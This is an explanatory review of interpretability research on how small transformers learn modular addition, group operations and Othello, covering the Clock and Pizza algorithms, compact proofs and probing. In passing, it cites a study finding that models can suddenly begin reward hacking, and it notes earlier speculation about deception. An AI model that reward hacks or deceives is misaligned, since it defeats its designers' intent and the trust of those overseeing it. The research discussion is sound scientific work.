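Researchers could not have used either measure to watch the run as it happened, because both require the key frequencies, which researchers find by analysing the network at the end of training. They can then apply the measures to copies saved earlier in the run. The calculation also uses the network's scores on the test pairs, as Nanda had pointed out in a footnote to the post.

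The ICLR paper acknowledged that its measures were specific to small networks on one task, and that it offered no general way to predict when a sudden change would come. Golechha's *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks* (2024) proposed three new measures for networks trained on real-world data. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), grokking is still the setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely.

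### What changed between post and paper

| Claim | In the post | In the paper |
|---|---|---|
| The network uses the trigonometric algorithm | Tested in depth on one network | Kept, with more tests and more networks |
| Grokking is a random walk between solutions | "Disproved" | Still rejected, in milder words |
| Grokking depends on weight decay | Less weight decay delays it | Sharpened: these networks need weight decay or other regularisation |
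| Phase changes explain grokking and are everywhere | The most important claim | Largely gone from the main text |
| Rounding causes many of the spikes in loss | Explained in detail | Not in the main text |
| Dangerous abilities could appear suddenly | Deception, as speculation | Reward hacking, as motivation |

The claim about weight decay became stronger, perhaps too strong. Nanda and colleagues found that their own networks did not grok without some form of regularisation, and described this as evidence that weight decay "is necessary for grokking". Power and colleagues had already reported grokking without weight decay. Golechha later found grokking outside the expected range of weight sizes, and challenged the related view that weight size is the main cause.

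The largest cut was to the speculation about phase changes. In the post, Nanda had asked how training could ever produce a circuit whose parts are useless on their own, and had offered three possible answers:

- The random starting weights might already contain weak versions of all the parts, which training then strengthens together.
- The network might wander until it happens on a half-formed circuit.
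- One part might be useful by itself and develop first, as a light-sensitive membrane might have come before the lens of an eye.

Nanda thought the first answer explained most of what was happening. In the comments, he cited a video by Eric Michaud, another grokking researcher, which showed that the embeddings already formed a rough circle at the start of training when plotted on the axes that mattered at the end. He also said the evidence for choosing between the first two answers was fairly weak. The main text of the paper discusses none of the three answers. This makes the paper more reliable, because readers can't mistake these guesses for results, but it also omits the question of how such circuits form.

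The discussion of AI risk changed in a similar way. Instead of deception, Nanda and colleagues mentioned reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective by means its designers did not want. They could cite a published experiment by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who found that a model with as little as 30% more parameters could suddenly start reward hacking. Nanda and colleagues treated the risk as a reason to study sudden changes and did not claim to have measured it in their own experiments.

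### Who prompted the changes

OpenReview lists 11 replies to the paper by Nanda and colleagues and gives its publication date as 1 February 2023, less than three weeks after the preprint appeared. Conference review takes months, so they had almost certainly submitted the paper well before posting it on arXiv, and the preprint may already include changes that reviewers asked for. Comparing the post with the preprint therefore cannot show which changes came from reviewers.

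The conference abstract also differs from the one on arXiv. It does not name the three phases, and it omits the statement that grokking is not a sudden shift. It may be an older draft, but Nanda had already described most of the phases in August, so they did not originate with a reviewer.

The authors also had advice from elsewhere, and in the acknowledgements they thanked 35 people for correspondence and feedback, including Michaud and Ben Edelman, one of Barak's co-authors on the paper that introduced progress measures. They did not mention the anonymous reviewers, but many authors leave reviewers out, so the omission is weak evidence about how much the reviews helped.

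The October revision came five months after the conference, too late for an ICLR reviewer to have required it. In one version of the paper, Nanda and colleagues analysed the network's four attention heads, which move information between tokens, in the main text. In another, they summarised this analysis in a sentence and put the details in an appendix. Two of the heads help to multiply the waves, and the other two make the embeddings larger. The figures for the ablations and the training phases are the same in both versions.

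Nanda's own review of the post for LessWrong's Annual Review is the best evidence of what the academic route contributed. ICLR was his first serious experience of peer review, and he found it "very tedious and irritating", but he thought submitting the work had made the writing, ideas and experiments much better and clearer. He attributed this largely to Chan's skills, and said Chan had done almost all the work of meeting academic conventions. His one complaint about the result was that some of the more interesting speculation had ended up in Appendix E.

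This suggests that the conference helped mainly by giving the authors a reason to rewrite the work and run more experiments. Nanda mentioned no specific reviewer objection that changed a result. But he was looking back on a single paper and could not know how much Chan would have improved it without a conference to aim for.

The paper had more than 100 citations in less than a year, although Nanda thought many of the citing papers mentioned it only to show that mechanistic interpretability existed. He believed that acceptance had made the work look more legitimate and easier to cite, but he guessed that less than half of the work's benefit in drawing people into the field came from academic publication. He thought Twitter, where the work had received about 1,000 likes and 300,000 views, had done much more to make people aware of it.

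## 2023 to 2026: retests of the modular-addition circuit by other groups

In June 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues at MIT reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change to the network's design led it to learn a different algorithm. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One network had ordinary attention, like the network that Nanda and colleagues had analysed. The other had constant attention, which gives every token the same weight, so it could only add the two embeddings together. Both networks placed the numbers on circles and learned the task perfectly. Zhong and colleagues named the 2022 algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

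### The Clock and the Pizza

Both algorithms represent each number as a point on a circle. The Clock adds the two points' angles, so every pair with the same sum gives the same point on the circle. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points, which is usually inside the circle. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints at different distances from the centre, but they all lie on one line through it. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network finds the answer by identifying which line the midpoint is on.

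For example, with p = 7 and k = 1, the midpoints of pairs that add up to 2 lie on a line at 51.4 degrees. The table shows the score each algorithm gives the right answer.

| Pair | Midpoint's distance from the centre | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 + 5 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0 + 2 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 3 + 6 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 |

The midpoints for 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 are on the opposite side of the centre from the other two, so the network cannot use the midpoint's angle directly. That angle is half of w(a+b), sometimes with an extra half-turn. Doubling it gives w(a+b), because the extra half-turn becomes a full turn. The network can double an angle t with the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons are enough to produce an absolute value. The Pizza algorithm therefore doesn't need to multiply a value that depends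 on a by one that depends on b, which was the hard step in the 2022 algorithm.

The formulas for the scores differ by one factor:

- Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It makes the Pizza unreliable for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre and every answer scores close to zero. Networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the Pizza network's embeddings, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, the Pizza network's accuracy was 91.4% and the Clock network's was 100%.

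Two measurements distinguish the algorithms. Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The responses are identical in the Pizza, where only the sum of the embeddings matters, but generally differ in the Clock. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37% for the constant-attention network and 33.36% for the ordinary one. Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference, a − b. It should be low for the Pizza. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. Zhong and colleagues also isolated each of the three circles in the constant-attention network and compared the scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%.

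Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with mixtures of constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock over a narrow range. Wider networks switched at a higher share, which they attributed to the wider networks' more capable neuron layers. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) also reports finding the Pizza.

This result casts doubt on the 2022 post's statement that a simpler network with no attention learned the same algorithm. A network with constant attention is nearly the same as one with no attention, so the simpler network may have been running the Pizza algorithm, and nobody was looking for the extra factor in 2022.

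### Whether the two algorithms are really different

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, December 2025) argued that the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm. The group took trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the inputs to all the neurons that shared a frequency. If the Clock network had already added the angles by this stage, its inputs should form a circle. Instead they formed a filled disc, as in the Pizza network, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in both.

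Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues traced the disc to the input each neuron receives, which is approximately cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′), where the phases φ and φ′ shift the two waves. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the inputs depend only on the sum of the two embeddings, which gives the disc. If the phases are independent, the inputs form a torus (the surface of a doughnut). A network that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, produced a torus. Neither case gives a circle, and the researchers concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

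That conclusion is about the Clock as Zhong and colleagues described it, in which attention does the multiplication. It applies less to the 2022 post, because Nanda's approximation for how the neurons multiply starts from cos(wa) + cos(wb), the kind of input that produces a disc. The large differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the gradients and scores also remain despite the shared disc. The two kinds of network may start from the same representation and process it differently afterwards.

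### Extending the algorithm to permutations

Addition modulo 113 is a mathematical group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements. Another is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. If the 2022 algorithm reflects something general about neural networks, networks that learn other groups should develop a similar algorithm.

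*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, ICML 2023) reported that the modular-addition algorithm extends to other mathematical groups. Chan and Nanda had worked on the original paper, so this was not an independent test. The general algorithm uses a representation, which assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for their combination. The network looks up the two matrices, uses its neurons to multiply them, and multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each possible answer c. The score for c is the trace of the final product, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the formula from 2022.

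In a network trained on S5, the traces from two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and replacing the scores with this approximation cut the test loss by 70%. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the neurons' activations that encoded the product in the larger representation, the loss rose from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. They found the same pattern in seven groups, with two network designs and four sets of starting weights for each. But the networks varied in which representations they used, even when they differed only in their starting weights.

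Ten months later, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on S5 and on S6, the rearrangements of six objects, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, which ICML accepted in 2024. They concluded instead that the network was sorting rearrangements into cosets, equal-sized blocks defined by a smaller group inside the main one. For instance, all the rearrangements that put object 5 in first position form a coset.

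A neuron for this coset receives one number (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4) for each of the two rearrangements. The two numbers add up to zero exactly when the combined rearrangement puts object 5 first. Any other total rules this out, but ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so the network needs more neurons to detect them. Neurons for all 25 combinations of object and position are enough to identify any rearrangement of five objects.

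| | Chughtai and colleagues: matrices | Stander and colleagues: cosets |
|---|---|---|
| What the input weights hold | The entries of the matrices | A few distinct values, one for each coset |
| What the neurons do | Multiply two matrices | Rule out cosets |
| Why the scores resemble traces | The network calculates traces | The network counts the cosets that an answer shares with the right one |
| Effect of replacing ReLU with absolute value | No reason to expect an improvement | Better, since negative totals now count |

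The most distinctive test is in the last row. With absolute values in place of ReLU, the S5 networks kept perfect accuracy and their loss fell. Over 99% of the neurons in 228 networks also fitted the cosets of some smaller group at least partly, and most fitted almost exactly. When Stander and colleagues deleted the neurons that did not fit, 126 of the 128 S5 networks were as accurate as before. They could not find the matrices or the matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They argued that most of the earlier evidence, including the resemblance to traces, was equally consistent with cosets. The disagreement seems to have been friendly, since they thanked Chughtai for discussions and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

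Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. In Wu and colleagues' account, each circuit uses a small set of vectors that a representation's matrices shuffle among themselves. One representation of S5, for example, shuffles five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. They proved that a neuron's weights for one input have this structure exactly when they match a single representation and are constant on cosets.

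This explained why networks learn one of S5's two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The smallest set of vectors has five members for the common representation and ten for the rare one. The circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so the common representation takes 25 neurons and the rare one takes 100.

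The new account also has gaps. Formal proofs based on it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45 of the 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained, and many of the others departed from it in identifiable ways. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using cosets as described, and got results in the same direction. Passing those interventions was therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although failing them could have refuted it. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two accounts, but they describe their work in its abstract as a step towards doing so.

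The dispute was about how to generalise the algorithm, and it doesn't affect the explanation of the original network. That network performs addition modulo 113. Because 113 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the whole group and the one with a single element, so it has no useful cosets.

### Deriving the waves from theory

The experiments did not explain why training produces waves. Gromov (2023) made progress on this question in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, posted in the same month as the preprint by Nanda and colleagues. He studied a two-layer network with no attention, whose neurons square their inputs. Squaring cos(wa) + cos(wb) gives the product 2cos(wa)cos(wb) along with other terms, so these neurons compute the product exactly, while ReLU neurons only approximate it. Gromov wrote down a formula for weights that solve the task with 100% accuracy and found that training produced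 approximately the same weights.

Gromov's networks also grokked without explicit regularisation, though regularisation made them grok sooner and with less data. This is further evidence against the ICLR paper's statement that weight decay is necessary for grokking. In *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), Gromov and three colleagues extended the formula to modular multiplication and to sums of many numbers, and again found similar weights in trained networks.

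In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) studied which weights of limited size make a network's smallest margin as large as possible, a standard that training might favour. The margin is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong score. They proved that for modular addition, each neuron in the best network has a single frequency, and the neurons together use every available frequency. In this setting, the waves follow from the objective rather than from chance in one training run.

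The proof relies on some strong assumptions. Its neurons square their inputs, and it measures the size of the weights in a non-standard way. It also requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons, which is 448 for p = 113. The 2022 network had enough neurons, with 512, but it used only five frequencies, while the theorem calls for all 56.

### One description for many networks

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that one-layer networks with fixed inputs learned nearly all the frequencies. Adding trainable embeddings or a second layer sharply reduced the number they learned. This is consistent with the 2022 network, which had trainable embeddings and used only a few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues said they did not know why the drop occurs.

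They did show why a few frequencies are enough. In their model, a network picks m frequencies at random from those available for the modulus n and adds up the cosines with equal weights. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so four random frequencies have at least an even chance of giving the right answer a lead of more than 0.4. The number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of n, and the number in trained networks grew at about the same rate.

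McCracken and colleagues claim more broadly that all these networks approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result in number theory that recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to one coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and only one number below 91 is in both cosets. A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, so they instead define approximate cosets, which are runs of numbers that are neighbours on the circle for a given frequency. A neuron is active when the answer may be in its run, and the runs for different frequencies overlap at the right answer.

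The experiments covered transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, many settings, and both prime and composite moduli. In the first layer, a sum of one wave in a and one in b described nearly all the neurons well. In most settings, the researchers could replace the neurons with fitted waves, and the network still answered every problem correctly. Later layers in transformers also needed waves in a + b, the form Nanda and colleagues had described. With the composite modulus 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that gave exact cosets.

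The evidence for single-frequency waves is broad, but the approximate cosets add less than the paper's title suggests. A cosine is positive over one continuous stretch of its circle, so any neuron that follows a single wave will be active on a run of neighbouring points on that circle. The preference for exact cosets at modulus 66 is better evidence because it does not follow from waves alone.

### How training selects the frequencies

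In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (February 2026), He, Wang and colleagues tracked the frequencies from the start of training. They trained a two-layer network with 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 23. Every neuron settled on one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. Each neuron's output is noisy, but neurons with the same frequency have evenly spread phases, so their errors cancel when the network sums their outputs.

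At the start of training, each neuron contains a random mixture of all frequencies. He and colleagues proved, for a simplified network, that one frequency comes to dominate each neuron, and that which one depends on the starting weights. A frequency is more likely to dominate if it starts with a large amplitude and its input and output phases are already close to the required alignment. This supports Nanda's guess in 2022 that the random starting weights already contain weak versions of the circuit's parts.

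Later papers disagree about how general this is. In June 2026, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, by the same team, proved a similar result for groups in general. In their idealised version of training, each neuron starts from random weights and almost always ends up with a single representation. In August, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* showed that a network with only one neuron need not settle on a single frequency. In October, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* criticised an earlier analysis for assuming that waves were the right way to describe the weights. The paper instead derived the dominant frequencies from statistics of the training data, in a network trained with some wrong labels. All of these analyses concern networks simpler than the 2022 transformer.

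### Addition in large language models

The best evidence from large models is in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), which covers ordinary addition in three language models. The models represent numbers on a helix, a spring-shaped curve, so a number's position reflects both its size and its place in a repeating cycle. At the last token before the answer, helices for the two numbers being added, a and b, and for their sum, a + b, described the activations well. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for a + b fitted better than a general-purpose statistical summary with 27 dimensions. In one model, neuron layers 14 to 18 built this helix, and later layers used it to produce the answer.

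The researchers took this as compelling evidence for the Clock, because calculating the helix for the sum is the algorithm's central step. This inference is less certain than the measurements, because a model could calculate the sum in some other way and then store it on a helix. The Clock and the Pizza also show that networks with the same circular embeddings can give different scores. Still, few people would have predicted from a network trained only to add modulo 113 that models trained on ordinary text represent numbers with waves.

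### The verdict in October 2026

The original finding that these networks use waves at a few frequencies and produce scores that follow cos(w(a+b−c)) has held up very well. Groups with no connection to Nanda and Lieberum have found waves in networks with other moduli, designs and numbers of layers. Zhong and colleagues also compared networks against a rival formula, and still found that the network most like the original behaved like the Clock, their name for the original algorithm.

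The explanation has mostly held up. Researchers still accept that the network turns addition into rotation, and theory now gives reasons why training produces waves. They still disagree about how the network combines the two inputs. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the essential computation happens in the neurons, and attention contributes less than later descriptions of the Clock implied.

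The 2022 algorithm describes fewer networks than it first seemed to. Just making attention constant produces scores that the original formula fits much less well. Zhong and colleagues also found that only about a third of their one-layer transformers, and about a tenth of those with two to four layers, had clearly circular embeddings. Their test may have been too strict, because it requires an almost pure wave in each of the embeddings' four main dimensions, so a network that mixes two frequencies in one dimension would fail. McCracken and colleagues found waves in nearly all first-layer neurons in similar networks. As of October 2026, the evidence indicates that small networks usually learn modular addition using waves, and that the exact 2022 algorithm is one version of this solution. There is good evidence of the waves in large language models, but not yet of the algorithm.

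## Why results on small models were easy to verify

Other groups could retest the modular-addition circuit often because each test took little time and computing power. The network has only 12,769 possible inputs, each with one right answer. Training takes minutes, the weights are few enough to examine directly, and anyone can download the code. Each of these facts rules out a kind of mistake that is still possible in work on large language models.

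### Few inputs and exact answers

Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, repeated the 2022 analysis after working through ARENA, a course that covers interpretability. Balcells first ran all 12,769 input pairs (a, b) through the network and saved every activation. Because a and b can each take 113 values, a 113 × 113 grid could show one neuron's activations for every possible input, with a along one side and b along the other. The grids show repeating patterns.

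When researchers test a model on every possible input, they cannot miss an exception by failing to sample it. They cannot do this with a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of only ten tokens, and researchers test a tiny fraction of them. If all their prompts are short questions in English, they may not notice that a finding fails in long conversations or other languages.

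When a small model is trained on arithmetic, its answers can be checked by calculation. If the network answers 38 to 100 + 50 after an ablation, the ablation has caused an error. With a chat model, a person or another model has to classify each reply as a refusal or not, so a change in the refusal rate may partly reflect classification mistakes.

Knowing the mathematics of the task also helps readers catch errors in reports. For example, *Deconstructing Grokking*, a newcomer's replication with the same modulus, describes the trained embeddings as a circle on which numbers such as 5 and 6 are neighbours. Those numbers are neighbours only at frequency 1, but the replication's ablations used frequencies 12, 14 and 19, where the neighbours of 5 include 52, 13 and 11 respectively. The description is therefore probably wrong for that network, although the ablations do support the algorithm. Removing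 the three frequencies cut accuracy from 99% to about 1%, while removing three random ones lowered it by only a point or two.

### Cheap training and readable weights

*Grokking on modular addition* reports that the public replication took 21 minutes on a data-centre graphics card and takes roughly three hours on an ordinary processor. The page also describes an earlier run with the same settings, random seed and training data. That network used five frequencies and got 99.84% of the test pairs right, while the later one used four and got them all right. The results probably differed because graphics cards do not always add numbers in the same order, and tiny rounding differences grew over 40,000 updates.

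Someone who studied only one of these networks could have wrongly concluded that the settings determined its frequencies. Repeated training guards against this mistake and takes little compute at this size. For *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small networks at 11 to 12 minutes each, or about 29 hours in total on one graphics card. The newcomer's replication covered 29 runs, seven of which had not grokked after 10,000 epochs. Some of the seven may have needed longer, since the test loss of the 2022 network was still falling after epoch 10,000. Companies rarely train a large language model twice with different seeds, so outsiders can't tell which of its features would reappear in a second run.

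The modular-addition network has about 226,000 weights, going by its published dimensions. Balcells multiplied the tables of weights between the input and the neurons. This gave one table for each attention head, showing how strongly each of the 113 numbers drives each of the 512 neurons before attention adjusts the amounts. The waves appear in this table too, so they cannot be a side effect of which inputs someone chose to run. Researchers can't read hundreds of billions of weights this way. They usually record activations on selected texts instead, and may miss a component that is inactive on all of them.

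The notebook that Nanda and Lieberum published with their post lets a reader reproduce the figures and change any step. Balcells downloaded saved weights and measured a loss of 2.02 × 10⁻⁷, in line with the post's figure of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Rerunning an analysis on the same weights exposes errors in the code or the reporting, and training a new network shows whether the first result was luck. Outsiders can rerun an analysis on a language model whose weights are public, but they can seldom afford to train a new one, and they can do neither if a company keeps the weights private.

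### Compact proofs

Running a network on every input gives its exact accuracy but doesn't show how it works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test of an explanation, which is whether it can be used to prove a minimum accuracy for the network using far less computation than running every input.

Each proof combines a mathematical argument with a calculation. The argument shows that the calculation can never overstate the accuracy of any network of a given design, and the calculation is then run on the weights of one trained network. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. A poor interpretation makes the proof long or the guaranteed accuracy low, but it cannot make the guarantee false.

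They tested the idea on 151 transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. These networks are simpler than the modular-addition network, with a single layer, a single attention head and no neurons. On average, they were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

The networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. In the sequence 39, 39, 39, 40, the weights are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 1 : 3.44, so 40 gets 3.44/6.44, or 53% of the attention. Replacing any 39 with a smaller number increases that share, so this calculation covers all 256,000 sequences that contain a single 40 and three smaller numbers. The real proofs also have to allow for imperfect copying and small irregularities in the weights.

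Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of the proof, which rely on the interpretation to different degrees. The table gives the average results for four of them.

| Method | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole interpretation | 2 million | 70.2% |
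| The same, but treat related parts as independent | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second method cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and weakens the guarantee by less than five percentage points. It relies on a property of attention that ensures the network is right on a full sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers. The third method needs about one-sixteenth as much computation as the second, but its guarantee is much weaker.

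Shorter proofs need better understanding because anyone who skips part of the checking must assume the worst about that part. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts. On half of the inputs the first part is 10 and the second is 0, and on the other half the values are swapped, so the total is always 10. Finding the minimum of each part separately guarantees a total of only 0, because it combines two worst cases that never occur together. Someone who knows how the parts are related can guarantee 10 with almost no extra work. Gross and colleagues used a refinement of this kind to raise the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

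They also found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that matched the interpretation more closely. An explanation can therefore be graded by both the length of the proof and the strength of its guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats length as a measure of simplicity and the guarantee as a measure of accuracy, and points out that improving one tends to worsen the other.

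The main obstacle to a proof is noise. Trained weights contain many small irregularities with no apparent pattern. These mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof cannot rely on that without an argument for why they do. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the weight tables separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. Their network had one layer, and they suspected that in larger networks there is often no short explanation for why errors do not build up.

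Wu and colleagues used the same approach to compare explanations of networks trained on rearrangements of five objects. They built an idealised network that follows a given explanation exactly, and calculated how far the right answer's score leads the others in that network. They then calculated the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is larger than this maximum, the real network must give the right answer.

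Using their own explanation, Wu and colleagues calculated a guaranteed accuracy in 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds to run every input, and the time saved would grow with the size of the group. When they used the earlier coset explanation, the guaranteed accuracy was zero for every network. They did not treat this as a refutation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and some of theirs may have been needlessly pessimistic. Although a high guaranteed accuracy is strong evidence for an explanation, a low one may only mean that nobody has found the right proof.

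Yip and colleagues, who had all worked on the compact proofs paper, turned to modular addition and pointed out a gap in the earlier accounts. Nanda and colleagues had described the waves that enter the neurons and the waves that come out, but had not explained how the neurons turn one into the other. Researchers knew that this step worked because they had run every input. The proposed explanation, for networks with constant attention and a modulus of 59, is that the neurons approximate an integral:

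∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

The integral runs over one full turn of the phase φ. Each neuron has its own phase and acts like one of the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. Two measurements support this, since a neuron's output phase is almost exactly twice its input phase, as the formula requires, and the phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle.

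In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the real error of this approximation was 3–5%, but the lowest error they could guarantee without running all the pairs was 48–70%. Any guarantee below 100% shows that the explanation carries some information, though they acknowledged that they did not fully understand why the approximation works so well. The analysis also found weaker waves at twice each main frequency. These compensate for the Pizza algorithm's weak points, so the original formula fits the network's overall scores better than the Pizza formula does (98% of the variation against 86%), which people had not explained despite running every input through similar networks for more than a year.

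### Othello-GPT

The modular-addition network is an extreme case because researchers can test it on every possible input. Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on the board game Othello, has far too many possible inputs to test them all, but a short program can calculate the right answer for any of them. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour.

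In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received only the list of squares played, without the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, they removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy on the rest. On games that did begin with that move, only 0.02% of this copy's predictions were illegal.

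Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the network using probes, small classifiers that predicted from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which uses only weighted sums of the activations, was wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer. A nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, was wrong on as few as 1.7%. They concluded that the network represented the board, but nonlinearly.

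In a forum post in March 2023, Nanda reported that a linear probe works if it predicts whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). A paper for a workshop followed, by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Andrew Lee ran all of the paper's experiments, and Martin Wattenberg had also worked on the original study. Using the weights that Li and colleagues had released, they measured these accuracies at the best layer for each probe:

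- linear, black or white: 75.0%
- nonlinear, black or white: 98.7%
- linear, mine or theirs: 99.6%

The choice of labels matters because a disc's colour depends on the product of two values. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black if m × t = 1 and white if m × t = −1. If the network stores m and t along separate directions, a linear probe can read either of them, but it takes a nonlinear probe to compute their product, because no weighted sum of the two equals it. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc would be right about 76% of the time, which is close to what the linear probe achieved.

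A probe can accurately decode information that the network doesn't use, so both groups also changed the activations. Li and colleagues adjusted them step by step until the nonlinear probe decoded a different board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg added the direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" to the residual stream at each layer. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and counted both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed.

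| Change to one square | Errors with no intervention | Errors with the nonlinear method | Errors with the linear method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove the disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The original effect held up, since the network does represent the board and use it to choose moves, but the account of how it stores the board changed. Li and colleagues had an accurate label for every square, yet they reached the wrong conclusion because the network did not organise the board by colour. Exact labels rule out errors from mislabelled data, but researchers can still use them to test for the wrong concept. Because the result was easy to check, someone else was able to try another concept on the same weights within months.

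The linear account also has limits. From about halfway through a game, the network often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than where the probes can read the whole board correctly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg suggested that it may use simpler shortcuts late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Their interventions still worked on late positions, cutting the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network still uses the board at that stage.

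Later work extended the finding to other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that even a model with one layer and one attention head learned to play legal moves about 95% of the time, and that a four-layer model responded to interventions much as the eight-layer one did. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) criticised the earlier probing methods and applied a different one to seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. It too found evidence that these models learn the board's layout. They are much larger, but the task is still Othello, so the result does not show that a model trained on ordinary text represents the world similarly.

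### From one network to others

Checking one network completely does not show that another works the same way. A compact proof applies to only one set of weights. Gross and colleagues could reuse their methods on all 151 networks, and on 604 more that handled lists of other lengths, but had to recalculate the guarantee for each one. Other explanations transferred less well. The one from Yip and colleagues requires each neuron to have the same main frequency in its input and output, which was true of every neuron in 100 of their 151 networks. Another 27 networks each had fewer than ten exceptions among 512 neurons, and the remaining 24 fitted less well, although all 151 had the same design and task.

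Moving to a different task is harder still. Chughtai and colleagues noted that the Fourier transforms that made the 2022 analysis neat are specific to modular addition. Researchers studying another task have to find an equivalent tool, which may not exist.

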